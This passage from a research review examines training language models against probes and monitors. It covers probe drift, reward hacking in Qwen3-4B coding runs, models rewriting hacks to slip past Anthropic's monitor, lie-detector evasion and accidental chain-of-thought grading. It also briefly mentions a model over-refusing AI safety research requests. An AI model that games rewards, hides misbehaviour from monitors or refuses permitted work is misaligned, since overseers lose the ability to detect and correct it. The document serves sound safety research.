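The most encouraging results come from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B to correct or withdraw false claims in its own long answers to questions on subjects such as law, medicine and biography.

To get labels, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, check about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers. It found support for 65% and none for 23%, and could not settle the rest. The team then fitted four probes to Gemma's activations. Two form the monitor. One locates each checkable claim in an answer, and the other estimates whether the claim is false, with an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. The other two probes supply the reward, one by scoring corrections and one by scoring retractions.

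When the monitor gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, the model must keep, correct or retract it. In one answer, the trained model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then added that it was not aware of a blocked deal in that year and advised the reader to check. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction because the Commission blocked the deal in 2019.

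The reward was the probe's estimate of whether the correction or retraction succeeded, read from the frozen copy. The starting model also checked whether the text was readable and specific, and text that failed received no reward or a small penalty. The maximum reward was 0.65 for retractions and 0.95 for corrections, because otherwise the model might have learned to retract everything. Computing these rewards over 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini search the web instead would have cost at least $344,000.

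### Where the 58% comes from

The paper's main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, counted as claims that Gemini marked as unsupported. This result is for the whole system, in which the monitor flags claims, the model drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes help choose one. The appendix gives enough detail to trace the fall in claims per answer, averaged over three training runs.

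| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no monitor | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Claims then fixed or withdrawn no longer counted | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model on its own. They are a side effect, because training rewarded the corrections and retractions, not the answers themselves. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so saying less does not explain the change.

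The 35 points arise because a model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Most of this effect needs no training. According to Goodfire's article on the work, *Features as Rewards*, the untrained model gets a reduction of 24.9 points when its own corrections go into the text. Including the claims it fixes, its total reduction with the monitor is about 31%. The trained model reaches about 57% when, like the untrained model, it drafts only one response per flagged claim, so training accounts for roughly 25 points of the total.

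Supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucinations less than training with the probes as a reward. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the labelled corrections and retractions they had used to fit the reward probes. The whole system then cut hallucinations by 39%, but without the monitor the fine-tuned model made as many unsupported claims as before. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the model hallucinated more.

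The training also had a drawback that the headline figure accounts for but doesn't show separately. When the monitor mistakenly flagged a correct claim, the model stood by it 37% of the time before training but almost never afterward, probably because the reward gave credit only for correcting or retracting. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the text that followed. In one, the model discussed the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then denied knowing of any such case, and kept alternating between the two.

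Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If it wrongly rejects some kinds of claims, the probes will learn the same error, and the evaluation will count the model's retractions of those claims as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which limits the risk of gross errors. Finding the same improvement with different evaluation tools would be better evidence that the answers became 58% more truthful rather than more likely to pass Gemini's grading.

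### Do the probes still work on the trained model?

The monitoring probes largely still worked after the model was trained. In the final tests they read the trained model's activations, so drift in those activations could have made them less accurate. Their precision, the share of flagged claims that were really unsupported, was 88%, and their recall, the share of unsupported claims they flagged, was 61%. With corrections inserted into the text, precision was 85% and recall was 56%. The appendix also allows a comparison with the starting model for answers without insertions.

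| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Of these, flagged | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| Other claims flagged by mistake | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Recall | 62% | 61% |
| Precision | 90% | 88% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The AUROC here treats the monitor's output as yes or no and counts every claim not marked unsupported as right, so it is lower than the 0.94 for the probe's full range of scores. By the definition used from the start, this signal survived. But the monitoring probes only determined which claims the model had to reconsider. Their scores did not enter the reward, so training never optimized against them. The result shows that a monitor can survive training against *other* probes fitted to the same model.

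In a harder test, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to help select the best of 32 responses, first reading the frozen copy's activations and then the trained model's. Of the selected responses, 55.5% fixed or correctly withdrew the false claim with the frozen copy's activations, and 55.3% did with the trained model's. They conclude that training preserved the probes' ranking, which would mean that a developer can discard the frozen copy after training.

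That is good evidence against serious drift, but weaker evidence about whether the probes can still find failures. Selecting from 32 responses helped the starting model a lot but the trained model very little.

| Model | Success with one response | Success with the best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17% | 31% |
| Trained model | 52% | 55% |

The gain after training was only about 3 points, so even a badly degraded probe could not have changed the success rate by much. Drift does not explain the small gain, because the gain was just as small with the frozen copy. The trained model's 32 responses may be too alike to offer much choice, or its remaining failures may score about as well as its successes. The second explanation would fit the familiar pattern in which training removes the errors a signal can detect and leaves the others. The reward probes' AUROC on the trained model's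 responses would settle the question, but the paper does not report it.

### Penalties that read the model in training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, had much less success. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks, each with a loophole in its reward, and ran every set-up with ten random seeds.

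In the coding task, a model could earn full reward without solving the problem. In the medical task, it earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography task, the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, so inventing facts could raise it. The monitors were a larger language model acting as a judge and probes fitted on data from outside these tasks. The probes read the activations of the model being trained, which Wong and colleagues consider the realistic case for large-scale use.

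Every coding run without a monitor ended in reward hacking, and most runs still did when the penalty for a flagged answer equaled the reward for a correct one. For the same text, probe scores averaged 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the starting model's (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37). Scores from probes fitted on the same data to layers further from the monitored one fell little or not at all, so a developer who had set one of those probes aside would have had more stable scores.

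In one run, a probe with a very low threshold did prevent reward hacking, and the answers looked normal throughout. Training reduced the share of answers it flagged from about 60% to almost zero, and every flag was a false alarm. When Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a fixed set of known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% before this training to 48% after it. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have called the run a success and kept using the weakened probe as a monitor.

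Fitting the probe to better data did not prevent drift either. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to answers from three unmonitored coding runs, and it had an AUROC of 0.98 on test data. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, the model didn't hack and the probe's scores didn't drift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed most of the hacking, but its scores for the same text fell by 0.32.

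### Why starting accuracy was a poor guide

To find out how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random, so that the errors followed no pattern a model could learn. Versions with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at helping the model learn to solve problems.

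The reward arithmetic helps explain this. A correct program earns 3 points, any program that compiles earns 0.5, and a flag subtracts 3. By the time hacking appears, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. Wong and colleagues calculate the average rewards for the 90% monitor. The other rows are calculated the same way from the error rates they measured before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
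|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Only the 90% monitor rewards honesty more than hacking. The probe missed about half of the hacks from the beginning, so the reward would have favoured hacking even if the probe had never got worse. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether patterned errors matter. The judge provides stronger evidence because it did no better than the 70% monitor despite starting in a much better position, near the break-even point. This suggests that the judge's accuracy fell as the model trained against it.

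Two judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, were about equally accurate before training, at 85% and 86%, but their results differed. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems with the loophole closed when GLM 5.1 was the monitor, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. Adding reasoning helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

A second judge may not catch what the first one misses. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43 points. Wong and colleagues had three other judges, none of them used in that training, assess the same answers.

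| Judge | Role in training | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Monitor | −43 points | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | −34 points | −50 to −19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | −33 points | −51 to −14 |
| GLM 5.1 | None | −30 points | −48 to −12 |

The intervals are wide, but all exclude zero. As with ensembles of reward models, keeping a judge out of training protects it only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the judge used in training. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have shared fewer weaknesses.

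### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

A developer can also use a monitor without subtracting anything from the reward. Wong and colleagues tried what they call screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the update. They trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average.

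In this example, a group of four answers contains one honest success, one hack that the monitor flags, and two honest failures. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group average, before the method rescales these differences.

| Answer | No monitor | Flagged answer penalised | Flagged answer dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +1.50 | +2.25 | +2.00 |
| Flagged hack | +1.50 | −0.75 | 0 |
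| Honest failure | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Honest failure | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

A penalty pushes the model away from the flagged answer, so each update carries information about what the monitor flags. Dropping the answer removes its benefit without pushing the model away from it. In the coding task, training that used probes to drop answers showed no representation drift.

The weakness of dropping answers is that the model never learns that the behaviour in them is bad. Reward hacking could still appear through cases the probe missed. With judges, dropping answers worked no better than penalising them. Hacking also appeared in four of ten runs in which Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every successful hack. Those labels did not cover failed attempts or correct solutions that also tried to exploit the loophole, so both stayed in the training data. Wong and colleagues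 therefore recommend combining this method with a monitor that flags answers liberally, although dropping many answers leaves less data for each update.

Choosing the penalty's strength involves a similar tradeoff. Wong and colleagues measured the monitor's share of the reward over the first 20 steps as the average size of the penalty divided by the size of the other rewards. A larger share was correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift (−0.24), explaining only about 6% of the variation in drift. At the extreme, when the penalty had twice the weight of a correct answer and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that rarely answered correctly.

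### What could explain the different results

The frozen copy is the most obvious difference between the two projects. It prevents drift in the trained model from affecting the reward, which fits both the stable readings that Prasad and colleagues found and the drift in Wong and colleagues' runs, where the probes read the changing model. Goodfire credits the copy with stopping the gradient from flowing through the probes, but the policy gradient does not flow through them anyway.

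A frozen copy would probably not have helped in the coding runs, though. Wong and colleagues also scored the trained models' answers using the starting model's activations, which is what a frozen copy would have done. The probe's accuracy fell there too, before the drift began. A frozen copy keeps the probe's score for a given text from changing, but the developer still depends on the probe being right about the texts that training favours. Using a frozen copy also requires running a second model throughout training. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, considers any use of internal signals very awkward to fit into the systems that train frontier models, and sees the work as a long-term bet.

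The models also differed in how easily they could find honest behaviour that earned a good reward. Gemma could always say that it was unsure of a claim. Before training, when Gemma chose to retract a false claim, it did so correctly 69% of the time, so training mostly had to make it retract more often. Qwen3-4B initially solved only about 20% of the coding problems, and using the loophole earned as much reward as a real solution.

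Wong and colleagues tested this explanation by substituting easier problems. When the starting model could solve 49% of the problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, down from 100%, and hacking began about 70 steps later. Training for twice as long on the easier problems barely changed the final hacking rates, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

The biography task is the closest comparison because both projects used probes for hallucination. Qwen3-4B earned more reward by adding claims, even false ones, while Gemma earned reward only by dealing with a claim the monitor had flagged. Wong and colleagues' first probe penalty did not reduce invented facts. After they lowered the threshold, used easier subjects and dropped flagged answers, hacking fell by only 9 points. Their probe started with an AUROC of 0.68 and caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training.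 A stronger judge with a lower threshold and easier subjects cut hacking by 86 points. In the medical task, similar changes reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, whichever monitor was used, and performance with the probe fell by only about 1 point.

The monitor's share of the reward can't explain the difference alone. Prasad and colleagues' probes supplied nearly all of the positive reward, so the pressure on them should have been severe by Wong and colleagues' account. A small experiment suggests that the outcome depends on what else constrains the reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a number game like the one He and colleagues used. A probe identified correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98, but using it as the entire reward lowered accuracy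 by 22 to 25 points. Accuracy did not fall when they multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check, so that wrong answers earned almost nothing.

Prasad and colleagues had no exact check, but the starting model tested whether text was readable and specific, which limited what could earn a reward. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.02, 20 times that in Wong and colleagues' runs, although they reset its reference to the current model every 192 steps. They acknowledge that longer or stronger training might still defeat their safeguards.

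The projects differ in too many ways to tell how much the frozen copy contributed. Prasad and colleagues used reward probes that read only a frozen copy of the model, while Wong and colleagues used probes that read only the model being trained. Running the coding task both ways, with the same probe and penalty, would show how much of the drift comes from letting the reward depend on the activations that training is changing.

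## Should a diagnostic signal be kept out of training?

A frozen copy keeps a probe's readings stable, but the developer still uses the same probe to train the model and to judge the result. The developer can instead keep some signals out of training and use them only for checking. Most of the published argument about this concerns misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what its developers intend, and only part of it applies to factual errors.

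### Goodhart's law and the case for reserve

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, apply Goodhart's law to probes: a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target. To state this more exactly, let A be what the developer wants, such as a right answer, and let B be a favourable reading on the signal. The signal is useful if P(A | B), the share of answers with favourable readings that are right, is higher than P(A), the share of all answers that are right. But the developer measures P(A | B) before training the model to produce favourable readings. Training for B changes the answers, and among the new ones P(A | B) can fall to the original P(A) or lower.

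If an uncertainty signal flags fewer errors after a model is trained against it, the model may have corrected those errors, or the signal may only have stopped detecting them. The argument for keeping a second signal out of training is that it can be used to distinguish these cases, provided it doesn't miss the same errors.

### Discarding failures instead of training on them

The researcher Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that checking a model with a test is very different from training on the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises his example. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce aligned models. The developer also has an alignment test, which 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

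| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 |
| Pass the test | 90 | 90 |
| Fail the test | 10 | 810 |

If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea until a model passes, the final model has a 90 in 180, or 50%, chance of being aligned. Since 18% of candidates pass, this takes 5.6 attempts on average.

Suppose the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model would let it pass. Training makes that change, so all 1,000 candidates pass, but still only 100 are aligned. The chance of getting an aligned model is therefore about 10%, the same as with no test. MacDermott considers this outcome likely but not certain, because a penalty could affect training in other ways.

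He compares the two methods to looking for a French speaker by asking people on the street to translate a sentence. Asking without warning will probably find one, but a searcher who first puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation will mostly meet people who have looked it up.

Discarding failures achieves little when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a candidate that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing three independent tests of that quality would raise the chance to 7.5%, but tests that share errors, as reward models in an ensemble do, would add less.

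### When training on the test can pay

A published reply to MacDermott objects that training on a test can also increase the share of aligned models. Bayes' rule combines this gain with the damage to the test:

odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

The odds are the probability that a model is aligned divided by the probability that it isn't. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass counts as evidence of alignment. In MacDermott's example, the ratio is 9 and the initial odds are 1 to 9, so a pass raises the odds to even. The other rows below show what training on the test might do.

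| Effect of training on the test | Aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (test held out) | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Models learn only to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Some improvement, weaker test | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Large improvement, weaker test | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| Large improvement, misleading test | 50% | 0.5 | 33% |

In the fourth row, training on the test makes it much less informative but still produces a better result than holding it out. The last row describes a test that misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones. The reply's example is rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model that honestly reports small faults would score lower than a misaligned one that never admits any.

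The disagreement therefore depends on how often training fixes a fault and how often it hides it. Of the 1,000 candidates, 810 are misaligned and fail the test. If training made every candidate pass, it would have to fix about 49% of those 810 to match the 50% alignment rate from discarding failures. MacDermott's example assumes that training fixes none of them.

How often a model lies after training against a lie detector can vary widely. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by FAR.AI, a research organisation, in which human raters preferred deceptive answers unless a lie detector flagged them. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. The model lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, when the KL penalty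 was strong, or when the researchers used DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

A company that spends billions of dollars on a training run can't discard many runs. If it can afford only one, it can't discard any, and holding out the test leaves the chance of alignment at 10%, though the company will at least get an informative warning if the model fails. The reply suggests using good tests on small, disposable runs to learn which training ideas work, rather than to pick a lucky candidate, and then applying the best idea in the expensive run.

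### Related candidates and repeated checks

MacDermott's 50% also depends on the candidates being independent, which is unrealistic if they come from the same researchers, data and methods. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 20% of the ideas work, or hard, in which case none do. On average, 10% still work. Discarding failures then gives an aligned model 69% of the time if alignment is easy, but never if it is hard, because the developer keeps trying until a misaligned model passes. The overall chance is therefore about 35%, not 50%. A developer who just keeps trying also ignores the evidence from a long run of failures that alignment may be hard.

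Repeated checking can also make passing a test weaker evidence of alignment, even if the test never enters the reward. Suppose a developer responds to each failure by slightly adjusting the same model, which can change whether it passes but not whether it is aligned. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing when the model is misaligned and 90% when it is aligned, at least one of ten versions will pass 65% of the time for a misaligned model and almost certainly for an aligned one. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9 to about 1.5, and an eventual pass raises a 10% prior probability of alignment to only about 15%.

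Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges this problem. For the report, Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack was still flagged often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe issue. With up to 50 rewrites, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. The result still shows how much less a monitor can catch when a model adjusts to its feedback.

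### Should model internals be off limits?

The debate is most heated over internal signals such as probes. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the techniques they use to analyse that process. Developers use those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and he expects training on them to teach the model to evade them. He also warns that any decision based on a monitor's findings can create indirect pressure by influencing which model the developer ends up with. Developers face a similar choice about the reasoning that models write before answering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises against training this reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

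Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a narrower rule, under which developers can train on some measures of alignment as long as they keep another in reserve and train on nothing remotely similar to it. A July 2026 literature review discusses this rule and finds training on a model's internals acceptable if checks remain whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the training signal.

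The review relies partly on work by Taufeeque and colleagues, whose general deception probes became unreliable after models were trained on coding tasks that rewarded hardcoding the expected test results. A new probe fitted on answers to those tasks still separated hardcoded solutions from honest ones perfectly. Adding a probe penalty to the reward caused no more drift than training without one, and strong enough penalties led to honest solutions. The review contrasts this with an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when they fed the same text through the original and trained models, so training had changed the activations themselves in a way that helped evade the probe. The results probably differ because Gupta and Jenner's reward left the model no honest way to succeed.

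Under the narrower rule, it's debatable whether the hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues kept enough out of training. Their monitoring probes weren't used in the reward, but they read the same model as the reward probes and were trained on labels from the same grader.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Bronson Schoen, who argues that a model's internals are a natural choice for a signal to keep out of training because they come earlier in the process that produces an answer. A developer who trains on outputs can still look for problems in the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may only be hidden, and there is no earlier signal left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong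 side.

Nanda replies that "internals" covers many signals, which needn't all fail together. If training defeats a linear probe, a nonlinear one might still work. He is more worried about refitting the training probe every hundred steps or so, because this could push a model towards activations that no probe can read. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. (The experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues supports this, at least for one task.)

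Nanda also questioned whether internal signals were reliable enough to be worth reserving. Anthropic has since made more use of them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined activations during behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) adds that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As visible text becomes less informative, developers have more to lose if they damage the internal signals.

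*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), defends a different kind of training on internals. Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that using interpretability tools to train language models in the obvious way is almost certainly a bad idea, but argues that the human brain does something similar without the same flaw. In his account, people have a reward that responds to their beliefs, such as the belief that a distant friend is suffering. The reward changes what they want, while their beliefs keep adjusting to what they observe. An AI system built this way could have a probe that reads its beliefs and a reward that changes only its desires, so training wouldn't directly push the beliefs away from what the probe can read.

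Byrnes later added a correction, noting that if the system happens to come across a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the reward will make it repeat that plan. A plan that appears once in 10,000 attempts would appear in half of attempts after about 97 updates if each update raised its odds by 10%. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because the reward can't directly create such a plan. Language models, however, have no known division between beliefs and desires. A commenter on his article suggested gradient routing, which restricts certain updates to chosen parameters, but noted that suitable parameters might not exist.

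Goodfire makes a more ambitious case for what it calls intentional design, in which developers would use interpretability tools to predict what a model will learn from a piece of training data and intervene before it learns the wrong thing. This might avoid some of the problems with penalising bad behaviour afterwards. Goodfire describes intentional design as a long-term goal, and has a commercial interest because it sells a platform for training models.

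### How to test whether two signals fail together

Nearly all of these positions depend on whether the reserved signal fails independently of the trained one. It may not, either because both signals miss the same errors from the start or because training against one weakens the other.

A developer can measure the first kind of correlation before training. Suppose a model gives 300 wrong answers. The signal chosen for training flags 180 of them, and the reserved signal flags 150. If the two are independent, the reserved signal flags 90 of the 180 and 60 of the other 120. If they overlap as much as possible, all 150 are among the 180. The reserved signal's recall before training is 50% in both cases. But if training corrects exactly the 180 errors that the training signal flagged, the reserved signal's recall on the remaining 120 is still 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

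The second kind requires a training experiment. One proposal for misalignment tests is to take models with known bad behaviours and several ways of detecting them, then train against one detector. Researchers would measure how much the behaviour declined and how well the other detectors worked in the cases where it persisted. Checking the cases where it persisted is essential because fewer flags overall could mean that the model improved.

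Researchers could test uncertainty signals in the same way:

- They would choose one signal, such as sample agreement, and train a model to improve it.
- As a control, they would train a second model for the same number of steps without that signal in the reward, since ordinary post-training also changes the other signals.
- They would check both models' answers to new questions against known answers.
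- They would then compare how well stated confidence, a probe and cross-prompt disagreement rank each model's answers, and what share of the remaining errors each one flags at a fixed rate of false alarms.

Repeating this with a different trained signal each time would show which pairs of signals fail together. A low correlation between two signals before training isn't enough to show that they will fail separately, since Wong and colleagues' judges lost accuracy even though nobody trained against them.

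If training goes well, the model will make few errors, so the experiment will need many labelled answers. Estimating a recall near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors. A model that is wrong 6% of the time would have to answer about 1,600 questions to produce that many.

### What laboratories say they hold back

Anthropic says in its April 2026 report that it doesn't train directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors. When it fixes problems they reveal, it separates three kinds of data, much like training, validation and test sets. The monitors and audits serve as the test set. Anthropic reproduces each problem in a simple evaluation, which it uses like a validation set to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, different from both.

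Anthropic, for example, had seen too many refusals of requests about AI safety research. It traced them to an imbalance between existing datasets, which led to refusals of prompts with certain stylistic features, and corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. If refusals then became less common, that was better evidence of a real fix than if Anthropic had trained on such requests. Anthropic has left some other problems alone because it hasn't yet done the analysis this kind of fix requires.

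The report also shows how hard such a policy is to follow. Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions. Filters with access to written reasoning selected some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't know how much difference it made. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally put training pressure on many properties they meant to hold out, and that evaluations may then be badly misleading. The April policy describes one model, and the company has since published a broader *Risk Report* (August 2026).

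OpenAI had a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* cites the company's statement that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review explains why even a small exposure could matter. If a model revealed a misaligned goal in one attempt in 1,000, and the grader penalised only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing an overall measure of how readable its reasoning was. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

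These policies and accidents concern monitors for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention sample agreement, semantic entropy or calibration training, so it doesn't settle whether a developer should keep those signals out of the reward.

### Which arguments apply to factual errors

Bayes' rule applies to answers as well as models. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a developer uses a signal to decide which answers to show users. The signal accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so 91% of the answers users see are right. After the developer trains on the signal, it still accepts 90% of right answers but now accepts 60% of wrong ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. If the model's accuracy rises to 90%, then 93% of the accepted answers are right, and the training was worthwhile despite the damage to the signal. If accuracy rises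 only to 75%, then 82% of the accepted answers are right, and the developer would have been better off not training on the signal.

A developer can use a few hundred questions with known answers to measure whether training raised accuracy and how much it weakened the uncertainty signal. Nobody has comparable labels for hidden misalignment, which is the important difference, so a developer who damages a misalignment test may not find out. Without those labels, there is also no misalignment equivalent of training stated confidence on known answers with a proper scoring rule. That method pushes the signal towards accuracy instead of towards a favourable reading, so the case for keeping stated confidence out of training is much weaker.

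MacDermott's method also wastes far less work when applied to answers than to models, because a system can withhold a doubtful answer, or ask for another, without discarding a training run. This does not influence the model's weights as long as nobody uses the withheld answers to decide what to train on next.

Some fears about misalignment don't carry over to uncertainty signals. A model with hidden goals might recognise a test and deliberately pass it, even one its developers never trained on, whereas a model that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia isn't trying to hide anything. Goodhart's law still applies, because it doesn't require intent. The model that learned to answer 0 to every question got perfect agreement because training made the rewarded behaviour more common.

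Developers therefore have the most reason to keep a signal out of training when they have few known answers, which is also when they are most tempted to reward agreement or confidence. Disagreement across prompts would be a poor signal to reserve for checking a model trained for sample agreement, because it also falls when the model settles on one answer. Comparing the model's answers with a different model's, or with documents, depends less on how settled the model is but misses errors they share, so developers also need to keep some questions with known answers out of training.

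Factual error and misalignment overlap when a model earns reward by convincing its grader. Anthropic's training monitor did not reliably detect a hack in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Training then directly rewards unjustified confidence, even if the developer never chose confidence as a training signal.
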